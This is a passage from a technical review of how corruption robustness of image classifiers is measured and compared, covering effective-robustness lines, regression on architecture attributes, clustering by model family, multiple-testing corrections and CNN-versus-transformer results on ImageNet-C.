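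The same line also shows the ceiling effect. Extended to 90% clean accuracy, it predicts 68% accuracy on corrupted images, a drop of only 22 points. A network with those scores would look much more robust than ResNet-50 by either its drop or its ratio, even though both lie on the line.

Effective robustness depends on which networks define the line. Taori and colleagues fit it only to standard models, which are trained on the usual 1,000 classes without measures to improve robustness. A line fitted to every checkpoint in a collection would include the effects of special training recipes and extra data. Very accurate networks may also lie beyond the range the line covers, and then it is unclear whether they deviate from the trend or the trend bends.

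A network can lie well above the line and still be a poor choice. On a test that scores the worst of several neighbouring video frames, Taori and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks were on average 6.7 points above the line. But adversarial training lowered the accuracy of ResNet-50s on that test by an average of 8.5 points. They therefore also report how much modifying a network changes its shifted accuracy. They call this change "relative robustness", which is easy to confuse with relative corrupted accuracy.

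Effective robustness can also change during training. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues, 2021) tested networks pretrained on large datasets after every epoch of fine-tuning. On ImageNetV2, a newly collected ImageNet test set, the networks rose above the line and later returned to it, even though both accuracies kept improving. The study used natural changes in the data, so corruptions may behave differently. Still, two checkpoints with the same architecture could differ in effective robustness just because one developer stopped training earlier.

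### Four checkpoints compared

Kim and colleagues' results include four ViT-Base checkpoints that were all trained on ImageNet-1k with the AugReg recipe and differ only in patch size and input resolution.

| Patch size, resolution | Clean accuracy (%) | Noisy accuracy (%) | Drop (points) | Ratio | Clean rank | Noisy rank | Rank difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16, 224 pixels | 79.15 | 62.21 | 16.94 | 0.786 | 862 | 487 | −375 |
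| 16, 384 pixels | 81.10 | 60.23 | 20.87 | 0.743 | 676 | 524 | −152 |
| 32, 224 pixels | 74.90 | 58.44 | 16.46 | 0.780 | 1,075 | 569 | −506 |
| 32, 384 pixels | 78.75 | 59.65 | 19.10 | 0.757 | 893 | 539 | −354 |

Averaged over the two resolutions, patch 32 has 2.2 points lower accuracy on noisy images than patch 16, but its drop from clean accuracy is 1.1 points smaller. The larger patch is therefore more robust if robustness is measured by the drop.

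At 224 pixels, the adjusted measures also disagree with each other. Patch 32 is slightly better on the drop and much better on rank difference, while patch 16 is slightly better on the ratio. Going from patch 16 to patch 32 costs 4.25 points of clean accuracy and 3.77 points of noisy accuracy, or 0.89 noisy points for each clean point. Whether that counts as robust depends on how large a loss one expected:

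- The drop assumes a loss of 1 noisy point per clean point, so patch 32 did better than expected.
- The ratio assumes a loss of about 0.79, so patch 32 did worse than expected.
- Rank difference has no fixed rate. Between these two checkpoints, a clean point is worth about 50 places and a noisy point about 22, so the measure acts as if the expected loss were 2.3 noisy points per clean point.

Most of patch 32's 131-place advantage comes from that last rate. If a noisy point were also worth 50 places, the advantage would be about 24 places. This isn't necessarily a mistake in the measure. Noisy accuracies are more spread out in this part of the collection, possibly because an extra clean point usually brings more than one extra noisy point. But training recipes also spread the checkpoints out under noise, and ranks can't separate the two causes.

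Kim and colleagues do not fit a line, so the four checkpoints have no effective robustness scores. On logit axes, any line with a slope above about 0.65 would put patch 32 ahead in effective robustness at 224 pixels. The rough line through AlexNet and ResNet-50 is steeper than that, but it comes from older networks and a mixture of corruptions.

The disagreement at 224 pixels also rests on a difference of only 0.48 points between the two drops. With 50,000 test images, the standard error of that difference would be about 0.4 points if the four accuracies were independent, and it is smaller in practice because every checkpoint was tested on the same photographs. Each checkpoint also comes from a single training run. This is probably best treated as a tie on both the drop and the ratio.

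At 384 pixels, the drop, the ratio and the rank difference are all better for patch 32 than for patch 16, because patch 32's accuracy is 2.35 points lower on clean images but only 0.58 points lower on noisy ones. For a noisy camera, patch 16 at 224 pixels would be the best choice of the four because it has the highest noisy accuracy.

### How well the line fits

Clean accuracy is often an excellent predictor of accuracy under natural changes in the data. Taori and colleagues report an $r^2$, the share of variation that a linear fit explains, of 1.00 for ImageNetV2. It is 0.95 both for ObjectNet, which shows objects in unusual poses and cluttered scenes, and for a set of video frames. They attribute the lower value of 0.83 for a set of YouTube frames to a poor match with ImageNet's categories and perhaps to the small number of test images.

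*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) extended this work to more than 3,000 models, many of them trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny images in ten classes. It used the probit instead of the logit. The probit is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function, and it stretches the scale in much the same way. On ImageNetV2 and on CIFAR-10.2, a second version of the CIFAR-10 test set, either transformation raises $R^2$ from 0.98 to about 1.00.

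| Training data | Shifted test | $R^2$ on probit axes |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | Fog | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 | Brightness | 0.940 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 0.44 |

For CIFAR-10.2 and fog, Miller and colleagues also varied the training length, the amount of training data and settings such as the depth of a ResNet. These changes moved networks along the line but not away from it. If the same held for every corruption, design attributes would add little to clean accuracy as predictors of corruption error.

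Gaussian noise is the clearest exception, and Miller and colleagues offer a partial explanation based on a simplified problem. Two classes have means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and share a covariance $\Sigma$, which describes how much the data vary in each direction. A linear classifier has weights $\theta$, and the corruption adds independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to every pixel. Then

$$\Phi^{-1}(A)=\frac{\theta^{\top}\mu}{\sqrt{\theta^{\top}\Sigma\,\theta}},\qquad \Phi^{-1}(A_{\mathrm{corr}})=\frac{\theta^{\top}\mu}{\sqrt{\theta^{\top}\Sigma\,\theta+\sigma^2\lVert\theta\rVert^2}}$$

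where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the probit. All classifiers lie on one line only if the noise enlarges the denominator by the same factor for each of them. That happens when the data vary equally in every direction, which is not true of photographs. Neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, so photographs vary a lot in their coarse structure and little in their fine detail. Noise that is equally strong everywhere therefore does the most harm to classifiers that rely on fine detail.

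Miller and colleagues tested this idea by giving the noise the same covariance as the CIFAR-10 images, and $R^2$ rose from 0.44 to 0.93. The theory covers only linear classifiers, but it suggests why design could affect accuracy under noise beyond its effect on clean accuracy. A stem or pooling layer that changes how much a network relies on fine detail could move the network off the line relating clean and noisy accuracy.

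The value of 0.44 should not be carried over to ImageNet, because many corruptions follow a line more closely on ImageNet-C than on the CIFAR-10 version. But ImageNet networks with similar clean accuracy can still differ a lot. Taori and colleagues' results include five ordinary convolutional networks with clean accuracies between 69.0% and 69.9%:

| Network | Clean accuracy (%) | Average corrupted accuracy (%) | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (points) |
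|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-13 | 69.9 | 28.5 | −0.3 |
| VGG-11 | 69.0 | 28.6 | −0.3 |
| ShuffleNet V2 | 69.4 | 30.9 | −0.5 |
| ResNet-18 | 69.8 | 35.0 | +0.5 |
| GoogLeNet | 69.8 | 38.8 | +1.0 |

Corrupted accuracy varies by ten points across the five networks, while effective robustness on ImageNetV2 varies by only 1.5 points. Clean accuracy therefore leaves much more variation unexplained for corruptions than for this natural distribution shift. Architecture may be part of the reason, but the networks don't necessarily share a training recipe.

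Training alone can produce an even larger gap. A ResNet-50 trained with the augmentation methods DeepAugment and AugMix has 75.8% clean accuracy, almost the same as the ordinary ResNet-50, but 58.3% corrupted accuracy instead of 41.6%. Its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 is −0.1. Among the non-standard models, Taori and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.24) between effective robustness on corruptions and on ImageNetV2.

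### What is left after removing clean accuracy

Any variation in robustness that clean accuracy does not explain could reflect one general kind of robustness or many separate kinds. Djolonga and colleagues examined this using 23 robustness scores for their 39 networks. They regressed each score on ImageNet accuracy alone and kept the residuals, the parts that the regression did not explain. They then ran a principal component analysis on the residuals to find a few underlying patterns that account for most of their variation.

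For comparison, they shuffled the values of each score among the networks 1,000 times, which removes any real relationship between the scores. Only the first component explained significantly more variation than it did in the shuffled data. Networks that did better than expected on one test therefore tended to do better than expected on others, and the analysis found no clear second pattern.

This result is some evidence for a general kind of robustness, but it has other possible explanations. Sixteen of the 23 scores come from ImageNet-C (its 15 corruption types and their mean), so the component may mostly describe robustness to corruptions. The regressions also used raw accuracies, without a logit or probit transform. If several scores curve in the same way as clean accuracy rises, a straight line will leave similar residuals for all of them, even without shared robustness. Finally, 39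 networks may be too few to detect a weaker second component.

The analysis also does not show what causes the shared pattern. Some of the 39 networks learned from far more data than others, and Djolonga and colleagues found that larger training sets and larger networks improved results on all their robustness tests. Training set size or network size could produce a single component even if normalization, stage layout and other design details contributed nothing.

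### Clean accuracy as a mediator

Taori and colleagues call clean accuracy a "confounder", meaning something that distorts a comparison and that researchers should hold fixed. Holding it fixed makes sense for checking whether a robustness test measures anything that clean accuracy doesn't. It is misleading for estimating the effect of a design attribute, because clean accuracy is partly a result of the design. This makes clean accuracy a mediator, a factor on the path from cause to effect, and holding it fixed removes part of the effect.

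A simple linear model makes the difference clear. Let $X$ be 0 for patch 16 and 1 for patch 32, with everything else about the network and its training unchanged:

$$A=c_1+\alpha X,\qquad A_{\mathrm{corr}}=c_2+\beta A+\gamma X$$

The total effect of the larger patch on corrupted accuracy is $\gamma+\alpha\beta$, and the direct effect, with clean accuracy held fixed, is $\gamma$. For the checkpoints at 224 pixels, $\alpha$ is −4.25 points and the total effect is −3.77 points whatever value of $\beta$ is assumed, so $\gamma=-3.77+4.25\beta$. With $\beta=1$, the value implicit in the absolute drop, the direct effect is +0.48 points. With $\beta=0.79$, roughly the value implicit in the ratio, it is about −0.4 points.

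The causal model is a simplification because it treats clean accuracy as a cause of accuracy on corrupted images, when both come from the features the network has learned. No experiment can change a network's clean accuracy without changing something else about the network, so the direct effect is harder to interpret than the total effect.

Matching networks on clean accuracy can also introduce other differences between them. A patch-32 network with the same clean accuracy as a patch-16 network must have compensated for its larger patches, perhaps with more training data. For example, the 224-pixel patch-32 model pretrained on ImageNet-21k reaches 80.71% on clean images and 65.31% on noisy ones, ahead of the patch-16 checkpoint trained on ImageNet-1k alone. A researcher who matched networks by clean accuracy could easily compare two like these and attribute the benefit of pretraining to the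 larger patch.

Training data and training recipe differ from clean accuracy in that developers usually choose them separately from the patch size. Because they also affect both clean and corrupted accuracy, it makes sense to hold them fixed. A matched pair with the same data and recipe gives an estimate of the total effect without adjusting for clean accuracy, which is what someone choosing a network needs. The direct effect is of more interest to someone studying how a design attribute changes a network's response to noise. Researchers who use regression to study many attributes at once face the same choice when they decide whether to include clean accuracy as a predictor.

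## Estimating the effect of many attributes at once

A matched pair of checkpoints gives an estimate for one attribute in one family of networks. To estimate the effects of many attributes from a whole collection, researchers need multiple regression, which fits an equation that predicts corrupted accuracy from all the recorded attributes. Each attribute's coefficient is the expected difference in corrupted accuracy between checkpoints that differ in that attribute but match on everything else in the equation.

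### The full regression

For checkpoint $i$, the equation is

$$\operatorname{logit}(A_{\mathrm{corr},i})=\beta_0+\beta_A\operatorname{logit}(A_i)+\sum_k\beta_kX_{ik}+\sum_d\delta_dD_{id}+\sum_r\lambda_rR_{ir}+\varepsilon_i$$

where $X$ holds the design attributes, $D$ the training data, $R$ the training recipe, and $\varepsilon$ whatever the equation leaves unexplained. With clean accuracy $A$ in the equation, the coefficients $\beta_k$ are direct effects. Without it, they are total effects.

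Depth, width, patch size and resolution are numeric, and entering them as base-2 logarithms makes each coefficient the change in the outcome per doubling. Token mixer, normalization type and recipe are categorical and need dummy coding. For each attribute, one category is the reference, and every other category gets a column that is 1 for checkpoints in that category and 0 for the rest. If convolution is the reference token mixer, the attention coefficient compares attention with convolution, and the attention coefficient minus the MLP coefficient compares attention with MLP mixing.

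Suppose the attention coefficient is 0.2 (an invented value). The odds of a correct label are then 1.22 times as high for attention as for convolution, since $e^{0.2}\approx1.22$. That would raise accuracy on corrupted images from 50% to 55%, but from 80% only to 83%. The coefficient adjusts only for attributes included in the equation. If nobody recorded the length of training, the coefficient may partly reflect differences in training length between attention and convolution models.

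The equation also assumes that an attribute has the same effect in every network. An interaction term, the product of two columns, relaxes this. The four ImageNet-1k ViT-Base checkpoints from Kim and colleagues make a small example. Let $P$ be 1 for patch 32 and 0 for patch 16, and let $H$ be 1 for 384 pixels and 0 for 224. In percentage points, their accuracy under noise is

$$62.21-3.77P-1.98H+3.19PH$$

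The coefficient of −3.77 is the effect of the larger patch at 224 pixels only. At 384 pixels, the interaction term adds 3.19, so the effect is −0.58. Without that term, the best fit would give a single patch effect of about −2.2 points, which is too small a reduction at 224 pixels and too large a reduction at 384.

For the same four designs pretrained on ImageNet-21k, the interaction is −1.29 instead of +3.19. Either the interaction depends on the training data, or random variation between training runs is large enough to change its sign. Four checkpoints are too few to tell which, because four coefficients fit them exactly and leave no residuals for estimating the error. Larger collections have a similar problem, since twelve attributes have 66 possible two-way interactions and researchers have to choose which ones to include.

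### What published studies fit

No published study appears to have fitted the whole equation to ImageNet-C results. The studies of large model collections mostly report group averages, matched subsets, averages of the best models in a group, or rank correlations. Djolonga and colleagues used clean accuracy as their only predictor.

The regression in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa et al., 2021) is the closest to the full equation. *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?* (Harun, Lee et al., 2024) used a machine-learning model instead of a linear equation. *SEMASIA* (Pandolfo, Grimaldi et al., 2026) and *Image-Scale Robustness and Visual Recognition Performance* (Kirupakaran, 2026) fitted regressions to outcomes other than corruption error.

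| Study | Networks | Outcome | Predictors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geirhos and colleagues | 52 | Accuracy on 17 sets of altered images, including noise and blur | Transformer or convolutional, large or small training set, and their interaction |
| Harun and colleagues | 64, trained for the study | How well a network's features work on other datasets | Resolution, augmentation, number of classes, stem size, depth and three others |
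| Pandolfo and colleagues | Up to 1,697 from timm | 14 measures of a network's features | One training or size condition at a time, plus architecture family and dataset |
| Kirupakaran | 20 | Smallest image scale at which a network keeps a set share of its accuracy | Clean accuracy, number of parameters, architecture family |

Geirhos and colleagues started with one predictor and added others only when they significantly improved the fit. The final equation explains 58% of the variation in accuracy. Training-set size (p ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁹) and its interaction with architecture (p = 0.017) are significant, but architecture itself is not (p = 0.86). They don't report coefficients, so readers can't tell how large the effects are. Choosing predictors by their significance also makes the final p-values smaller than they should be.

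Because the equation includes an interaction, under ordinary dummy coding the p-value of 0.86 tests the effect of architecture only within the reference category of training data, so it does not show that architecture has no effect overall. Geirhos and colleagues do not say whether that category was large or small datasets. Their main text reports that transformers trained on about a million images already did better than standard convolutional networks, which is compatible with the p-value if the reference category was large datasets. The interaction estimate also depends on very few networks, since the 52 include only five vision transformers, plus CLIP, which uses a transformer as its image network. The equation has no terms for clean accuracy, normalization, depth or width.

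Kirupakaran does report coefficients. With $S$ as the smallest relative image scale that a network tolerates, $A$ as clean accuracy and $P$ now as the number of parameters, the fitted equation is

$$S=1.619-1.246A-0.006\log P$$

A network with ten points more clean accuracy therefore tolerates a scale about 0.12 lower. Adding the number of parameters raises $R^2$ only from 0.792 to 0.793. Adding architecture family raises it from 0.792 to 0.859, but this increase is not significant (p = 0.55). The test is weak because it has only 20 networks in seven families, two of which, Swin and ViT, have one network each. Family would have had to raise $R^2$ to about 0.92 to reach p < 0.05.

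The signs also need checking. Kirupakaran describes Swin-T, whose $S$ is 0.057 higher than predicted, as unusually tolerant of small images. But the paper defines a higher $S$ to mean that a network needs larger images, so Swin-T was less tolerant than its clean accuracy predicts.

Harun and colleagues trained gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, to predict their outcomes from eight variables. They used SHAP to divide each prediction among the input variables. The choice between a convolutional network and a ViT contributed least. Larger stems and excessive depth somewhat reduced performance on other datasets. The model explained between 44% and 73% of the variation, depending on the outcome. Trees can capture interactions not specified in advance, but SHAP values describe the fitted model, so they may not show which of two attributes matters if the two nearly always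 occur together and the model can use either one.

*CNS-Bench* (2025), which tests classifiers on images with gradually increasing changes, reports a partial correlation, a statistic closely related to a regression coefficient. Among DeiT3 vision transformers, model size had a correlation of −0.358 with accuracy on the changed images after removing the effect of clean accuracy. *CNS-Bench* concludes that better clean accuracy, not more parameters, explains the larger models' gains. But adding parameters may have improved clean accuracy, so this result is weak evidence about the total effect of size.

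*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) examines interactions more closely. It fine-tuned 40 pretrained networks on adversarial images using two loss functions, TRADES and classic adversarial training. TRADES did better for convolutional and hybrid networks, but the two were about equal for attention networks. An average over all 40 networks would have hidden this difference. The result may not hold for ordinary checkpoints, which are not fine-tuned for robustness.

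### Attributes that occur together

Regression can separate two attributes only if some networks have one without the other. Suppose a collection has 100 models, divided like this:

| | Batch normalization | Layer normalization |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution | 45 | 5 |
| Attention | 5 | 45 |

Suppose that layer normalization adds 4 percentage points of accuracy on corrupted images, that attention adds nothing, and that 90% of the attention networks but only 10% of the convolutional ones use layer normalization. The attention networks will then average 3.2 points higher, and someone comparing only the group averages would attribute the whole difference to attention.

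Regression avoids this error by comparing attention with convolution among the networks with batch normalization, doing the same among those with layer normalization, and averaging the two results. But each comparison sets 45 networks against only five. If networks of the same type vary with a standard deviation of 5 points, each comparison has a standard error of

$$5\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{45}+\tfrac{1}{5}}\approx2.36$$

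and their average has a standard error of $2.36/\sqrt2$, or about 1.67 points. With 25 networks in every cell, it would be 1.00.

This loss of precision is called collinearity. The two attributes have a correlation of $r=0.8$, and the standard error grows by

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-0.64}}\approx1.67$$

To make up for the lost precision, a researcher would need about 2.8 times as many networks in the same proportions. If the cells held 49, 1, 1 and 49 networks, the standard error would be 3.6 times as large as with uncorrelated attributes. With 50, 0, 0 and 50, the two effects could not be estimated separately, although many statistics programs would drop one attribute's column and still print a result for the other. With more than two attributes, $r^2$ becomes the share of variation in one attribute that all the others predict together.

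The result in this example depends heavily on the ten unusual networks. If all five convolutional networks with layer normalization were ConvNeXts, the regression would attribute part of the effect of ConvNeXt's other features to normalization. It therefore helps to count and identify the networks in each cell before fitting the regression. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) reports such counts for 64 vision models, for every pairing of training objective, architecture, training data and size.

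### Checkpoints from the same family

Standard regression formulas also assume that each checkpoint provides independent information. Take 100 checkpoints in 20 families of five, with a correlation of 0.6 between the unexplained parts of scores in the same family. For an attribute that is constant within a family, such as the token mixer, the rule of thumb for grouped checkpoints makes them worth

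$$\frac{100}{1+(5-1)\times0.6}\approx29$$

independent models. The usual standard error is then too small by a factor of about 1.84. A difference that seems to be three standard errors from zero, and so highly significant, is really only 1.6 away.

Attributes that vary within families behave differently. If every family has both patch-16 and patch-32 versions in equal numbers, comparing them within families cancels whatever its members share. With the same correlation of 0.6, the standard error falls to about 63% of the usual one. This is the main statistical advantage of matched pairs. If $d_j$ is the difference in corrupted accuracy within pair $j$, the estimated effect over $J$ independent pairs and its standard error are

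$$\bar d=\frac1J\sum_{j=1}^{J}d_j,\qquad \mathrm{SE}(\bar d)=\frac{s_d}{\sqrt J}$$

where $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the differences. The method needs no assumption about how the shared attributes affect accuracy, since they cancel.

Matched pairs show an attribute's effect only in families that come in both versions, and the usual libraries have no family with otherwise identical convolutional and attention versions. Pairs can also be related to each other. Harun and colleagues compared networks trained with and without augmentation in 256 pairs, and found that augmentation raised the share of performance retained on other datasets from 64% to 78%. But the 256 pairs come from 64 networks, each tested on eight datasets, so there are only 32 pairs of networks. The published p-value was calculated as if all 256 pairs were independent, though an effect this large may well survive a correction.

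A regression can use families of more than two models by giving each family its own dummy column. If every family has two models, the estimate equals the average paired difference. These columns, called family fixed effects, remove the effect of everything a family's members share, so the regression cannot estimate the effect of an attribute that never varies within a family.

Random effects are a compromise. The regression adds a term $u_j$ for family $j$ and treats these terms as draws from a normal distribution:

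$$y_{ij}=\beta_0+\sum_k\beta_kX_{ijk}+u_j+\varepsilon_{ij},\qquad u_j\sim N(0,\tau^2)$$

This allows estimates for attributes that differ only between families, but it assumes that the family terms are unrelated to the attributes. That assumption is doubtful here because families with layer normalization also tend to be newer and to have better training recipes. Statistical models of this kind can also be hard to fit. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025), a study of social bias in vision-language models, first tried separate categories for individual architectures and datasets, but used broader families after the fitting procedure failed to converge.

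Clustered standard errors leave the coefficients unchanged but widen their confidence intervals to allow for correlation within families. In *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (2026), a study of software, clustering by project made confidence intervals 2.4 to 19 times as wide, and only six of 15 effects stayed significant. Clustered errors are less reliable when there are few families, and a collection can easily have too few. The 80 torchvision networks in *Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models* (2026) form only 15 families, one of which contains just AlexNet.

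Pandolfo and colleagues use HC3 robust standard errors, which allow some observations to be noisier than others but, unlike clustered standard errors, assume that all observations are independent. Their largest comparison has 7,260 observations from at most 1,697 networks, so many networks appear several times. They include family fixed effects, which remove average differences between families, but observations of the same network can still be correlated.

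Model families can also be defined in more than one way. *Geometric Stability* (2026) sorts 170 timm models into 36 families and prioritizes training objective over architecture, so a ViT trained with CLIP belongs to the CLIP family. In a study of architecture, this definition would put networks with the same design in different clusters. Clustering by both architecture and training recipe avoids having to choose between them, if there are enough architectures and recipes.

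A more practical check is to fit the regression without one family and predict that family's corrupted accuracy. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) did this with language models, for example by leaving out every Qwen model. If design attributes predict corruption error, adding them to clean accuracy, training data and recipe should improve predictions for a new family. Kirupakaran also left out one family at a time, but recalculated the correlation among the remaining networks. The correlation stayed between −0.915 and −0.845, so no single family was responsible for it. This does not test how well the equation predicts the family left out.

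### Many tests at once

Studying many attributes usually means running many significance tests, and some will look significant by chance. Hesse and colleagues test ten setups on nine quality measures. One setup has three recipes, so there are 12 comparisons for each measure and 108 in total. If none of the 12 comparisons for corruption robustness reflected a real difference, and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one result with p < 0.05 would be 46%. At p < 0.2, the loosest threshold in their table, it would be 93%.

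Hesse and colleagues rely on that threshold to conclude that semi-supervised training harms corruption robustness. They call the difference statistically significant, but its single asterisk means that the p-value is between 0.1 and 0.2. A difference that large would be quite likely to appear in at least one of 12 comparisons even if semi-supervised training had no effect.

The Holm correction is a simple way to keep the chance of any false positive across $m$ tests at or below 5%. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with $0.05/m$, the next with $0.05/(m-1)$, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. With 108 tests, the smallest p-value has to be below about 0.0005. Asterisks for p < 0.05 don't show which results would pass, so studies of this kind should publish exact p-values.

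Researchers who get p-values by resampling also need enough resamples for a result to remain significant after correction for multiple tests. *Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models* applied the Holm correction to 96 tests with 100,000 resamples each and reported a corrected p-value of 0.00096. With 1,000 resamples, the smallest possible p-value would have been about 0.001, or 0.096 after multiplying by 96, so no test could have been significant.

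Corrections for multiple testing account only for chance, so they would not detect a fault in the evaluation, such as the one that probably produced the A1, A2 and A3 scores.

### Averaging the ten best models

In *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget*, Feuer, Joshi and colleagues (2023) instead sorted over 650 models into groups, for example by number of parameters, and averaged the robustness of the top ten in each. They reasoned that an average over all models would count against older releases. This is a sensible way to find out what the best available networks of each kind can do, but it gives little information about a typical network or about the effect of changing one attribute and leaving the rest alone.

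Comparing the ten best models from each group favors the larger group. In their collection, 438 models have fewer than 50 million parameters and 86 have more than 100 million. If accuracy in both groups followed a normal distribution with a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 8 points, the ten best of 438 would average about 69% and the ten best of 86 about 63%. The larger group would seem six points better only because it has more models. Drawing random subsets of equal size before picking the ten best would remove this advantage.

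Here, the bias works against the published findings. Feuer and colleagues found that the largest models did best, although that is the group with the fewest models, and that transformers did better than convolutional networks, although the collection has fewer of them (204 versus 385). Their 100 most robust models also include 54 of the 86 largest models (63%) but only 13 of the 438 smallest (3%).

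Besides unequal group sizes, comparing the ten best models in each group has the problem that those models are also likely to have the best recipes and the most training data. Feuer and colleagues trained some networks themselves, so the best-ten averages can be compared with results from networks trained on the same data. After training on the same 1.2 million or so images, a ResNet-50 averaged 66% on four sets of naturally shifted images, and a ViT-S/16 averaged 46%. But among the published models, the ten best transformers were ahead of the ten best convolutional networks. They attribute the difference mainly to newer transformer variants with modified attention or pretraining. If so, the best-ten average mostly reflects those modifications and can't show the effect of replacing convolution with ordinary attention.

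## Convolutional networks, transformers, token mixers and normalization layers

Published transformers do somewhat better on ImageNet-C than published convolutional networks of about the same size and clean accuracy. In the largest comparison, by Hesse and colleagues, both families average 0.81 clean accuracy and 40 million parameters. Relative corrupted accuracy averages 0.62 for the convolutional networks and 0.69 for the transformers (p < 0.05). The two families therefore classify roughly 50% and 56% of corrupted images correctly, so the absolute drop would also be smaller for transformers.

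Hesse and colleagues matched the two families by kind of training and parameter count, but they advise caution about the result. Their matching rules don't cover the training recipe, for instance. The single count in the results table, 46, is almost certainly the number of models in each family, because other two-way comparisons in the table have odd counts, such as 11 and 13, which can't be totals for two equal groups.

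The two groups also overlap in design, since some of the transformers, such as CoaT and FastViT, combine attention with convolution. The convolutional entries come mainly from three families, RegNet-Y, EfficientNetV2 and ConvNeXt, and include several networks more than once. The transformers come from many more families.

Other results from Hesse and colleagues suggest that the gap depends on which convolutional networks are included. In their comparison of training data, the ImageNet-1k versions of 14 convolutional networks average 0.67 and those of 16 transformers average 0.69. Eight of the 14 convolutional networks are ConvNeXt or ConvNeXt V2 models. This is weak evidence, because the two groups were not matched and the transformers are larger on average (85 million parameters against 69 million). But the gap is also small between two of the study's best all-round models, which have almost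 the same size and similar pretraining. The transformer EVA02-B/14 scores 0.81 and ConvNeXt V2-B scores 0.79.

### Two findings on MLP-Mixers

The first comparisons of transformers with convolutional networks were much smaller, and two studies from 2021 disagree about MLP-Mixers. *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs* finds that Mixers are more accurate on corrupted images than convolutional networks with similar clean accuracy. Mixer-B/16 has 76.5% clean accuracy and classifies 47.0% of ImageNet-C images correctly, while ResNet-50 has 76.1% and 39.2%. Even the larger Mixer-L/16, which has only 71.8% clean accuracy, classifies 40.5% of ImageNet-C images correctly, more than ResNet-50.

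In *Exploring Corruption Robustness*, Morrison, Gilby and colleagues (2021) tested 20 pretrained models: four convolutional networks, 14 transformers and two Mixers. They concluded that transformers were more robust than the other two kinds and that Mixers performed about as well as convolutional networks. They reported the same mean corruption error, 65.54%, for Mixer-B and ResNet-50.

This error differs from the usual mCE because Morrison and colleagues did not divide by AlexNet's errors and used only severities 2 and 5. Their printed formula subtracts one severity's error from the other's, while their text describes a sum, but the published values only make sense as an average of the two errors. Subtracting the values from 100% therefore gives ordinary accuracy on corrupted images.

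| Network | Token mixer | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy (%) | Corrupted accuracy (%) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Convolution | 26 | 76.0 | 34.5 | 0.45 |
| GoogLeNet | Convolution | 7 | 71.7 | 31.2 | 0.43 |
| Mixer-B | MLP | 60 | 72.5 | 34.5 | 0.48 |
| DeiT-Tiny | Attention | 5 | 71.9 | 39.9 | 0.56 |

Most of the disagreement comes from clean accuracy. Morrison and colleagues' Mixer-B is 3.5 points less accurate than ResNet-50 on clean images but ties with it on corrupted ones, so it loses less accuracy. It also beats GoogLeNet, whose clean accuracy is closer to its own. Taking clean accuracy into account, the Mixer does better in both studies, though by much less in Morrison and colleagues' data.

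Their Mixer-B has 72.5% clean accuracy, whereas the other study's has 76.5%. Their Mixer-L and both ViTs are also 3.5 to 5.7 points below the other study's versions, while the two ResNet-50s agree to within about 0.1 points. A mistake in pixel scaling would fit this pattern, because the ViT and Mixer checkpoints in timm need pixel values between −1 and 1, whereas most others, including ResNet-50, need values normalized with the ImageNet mean and standard deviation. The two studies may also have used different checkpoints. Either way, the exact tie between Mixer-B and ResNet-50 is poor evidence that MLP mixing and convolution are equally robust.

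DeiT-Tiny, the attention network, has the highest corrupted accuracy in the table above, even though it is the smallest of the four models, and GoogLeNet has the lowest. But DeiT is a ViT trained with a much newer recipe than GoogLeNet's, so the order may reflect training as much as the token mixer. Transformers also differ a lot from one another. CaiT-S24, a deep transformer, and Swin-S, a hierarchical one, each have about 50 million parameters and similar clean accuracies (83.3% and 83.0%), but their corrupted accuracies are 59.4% and 54.5%. This gap of nearly five points is almost as large as the one Hesse and colleagues found between transformers and convolutional networks.

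Researchers have proposed two explanations for transformers' advantage. One is shape bias, the tendency to classify an object by its outline instead of its surface texture. Morrison and colleagues measured it with images that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, and found that models with more shape bias generally had lower corruption error. But there are clear exceptions. Swin-T has slightly less shape bias than ResNet-50 (25.2% against 26.2%) but is almost 15 points more accurate on corrupted images, and AlexNet has more shape bias than either.

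The other explanation is that convolutional networks rely more on fine detail, which noise and blur destroy. *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs* tests this by filtering the fine detail out of clean images. Convolutional networks lost accuracy faster than ViTs. But the Mixers behaved more like the convolutional networks than like the ViTs, which does not fit well with the Mixers' lead over ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C. The ViTs' advantage was also larger on zoom blur and snow than on Gaussian noise. If reliance on fine detail were the whole explanation, their advantage on Gaussian noise should have been among the largest.

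### ConvNeXt compared with transformers

The case for attention weakened when later collections included ConvNeXt. The ARES benchmark, from *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, has enough networks to match some in pairs by clean accuracy. The paired networks all had ordinary supervised training on ImageNet-1k. Scores are 1 − mCE as percentages, so higher is better.

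| Convolutional network | Clean accuracy (%) | 1 − mCE | Transformer | Clean accuracy (%) | 1 − mCE | Transformer's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.9 | 23.3 | ViT-B | 75.8 | 34.3 | +11.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.7 | 26.6 | ViT-S | 74.4 | 32.0 | +5.4 |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 81.5 | 40.4 | T2T-14 | 81.6 | 46.8 | +6.4 |
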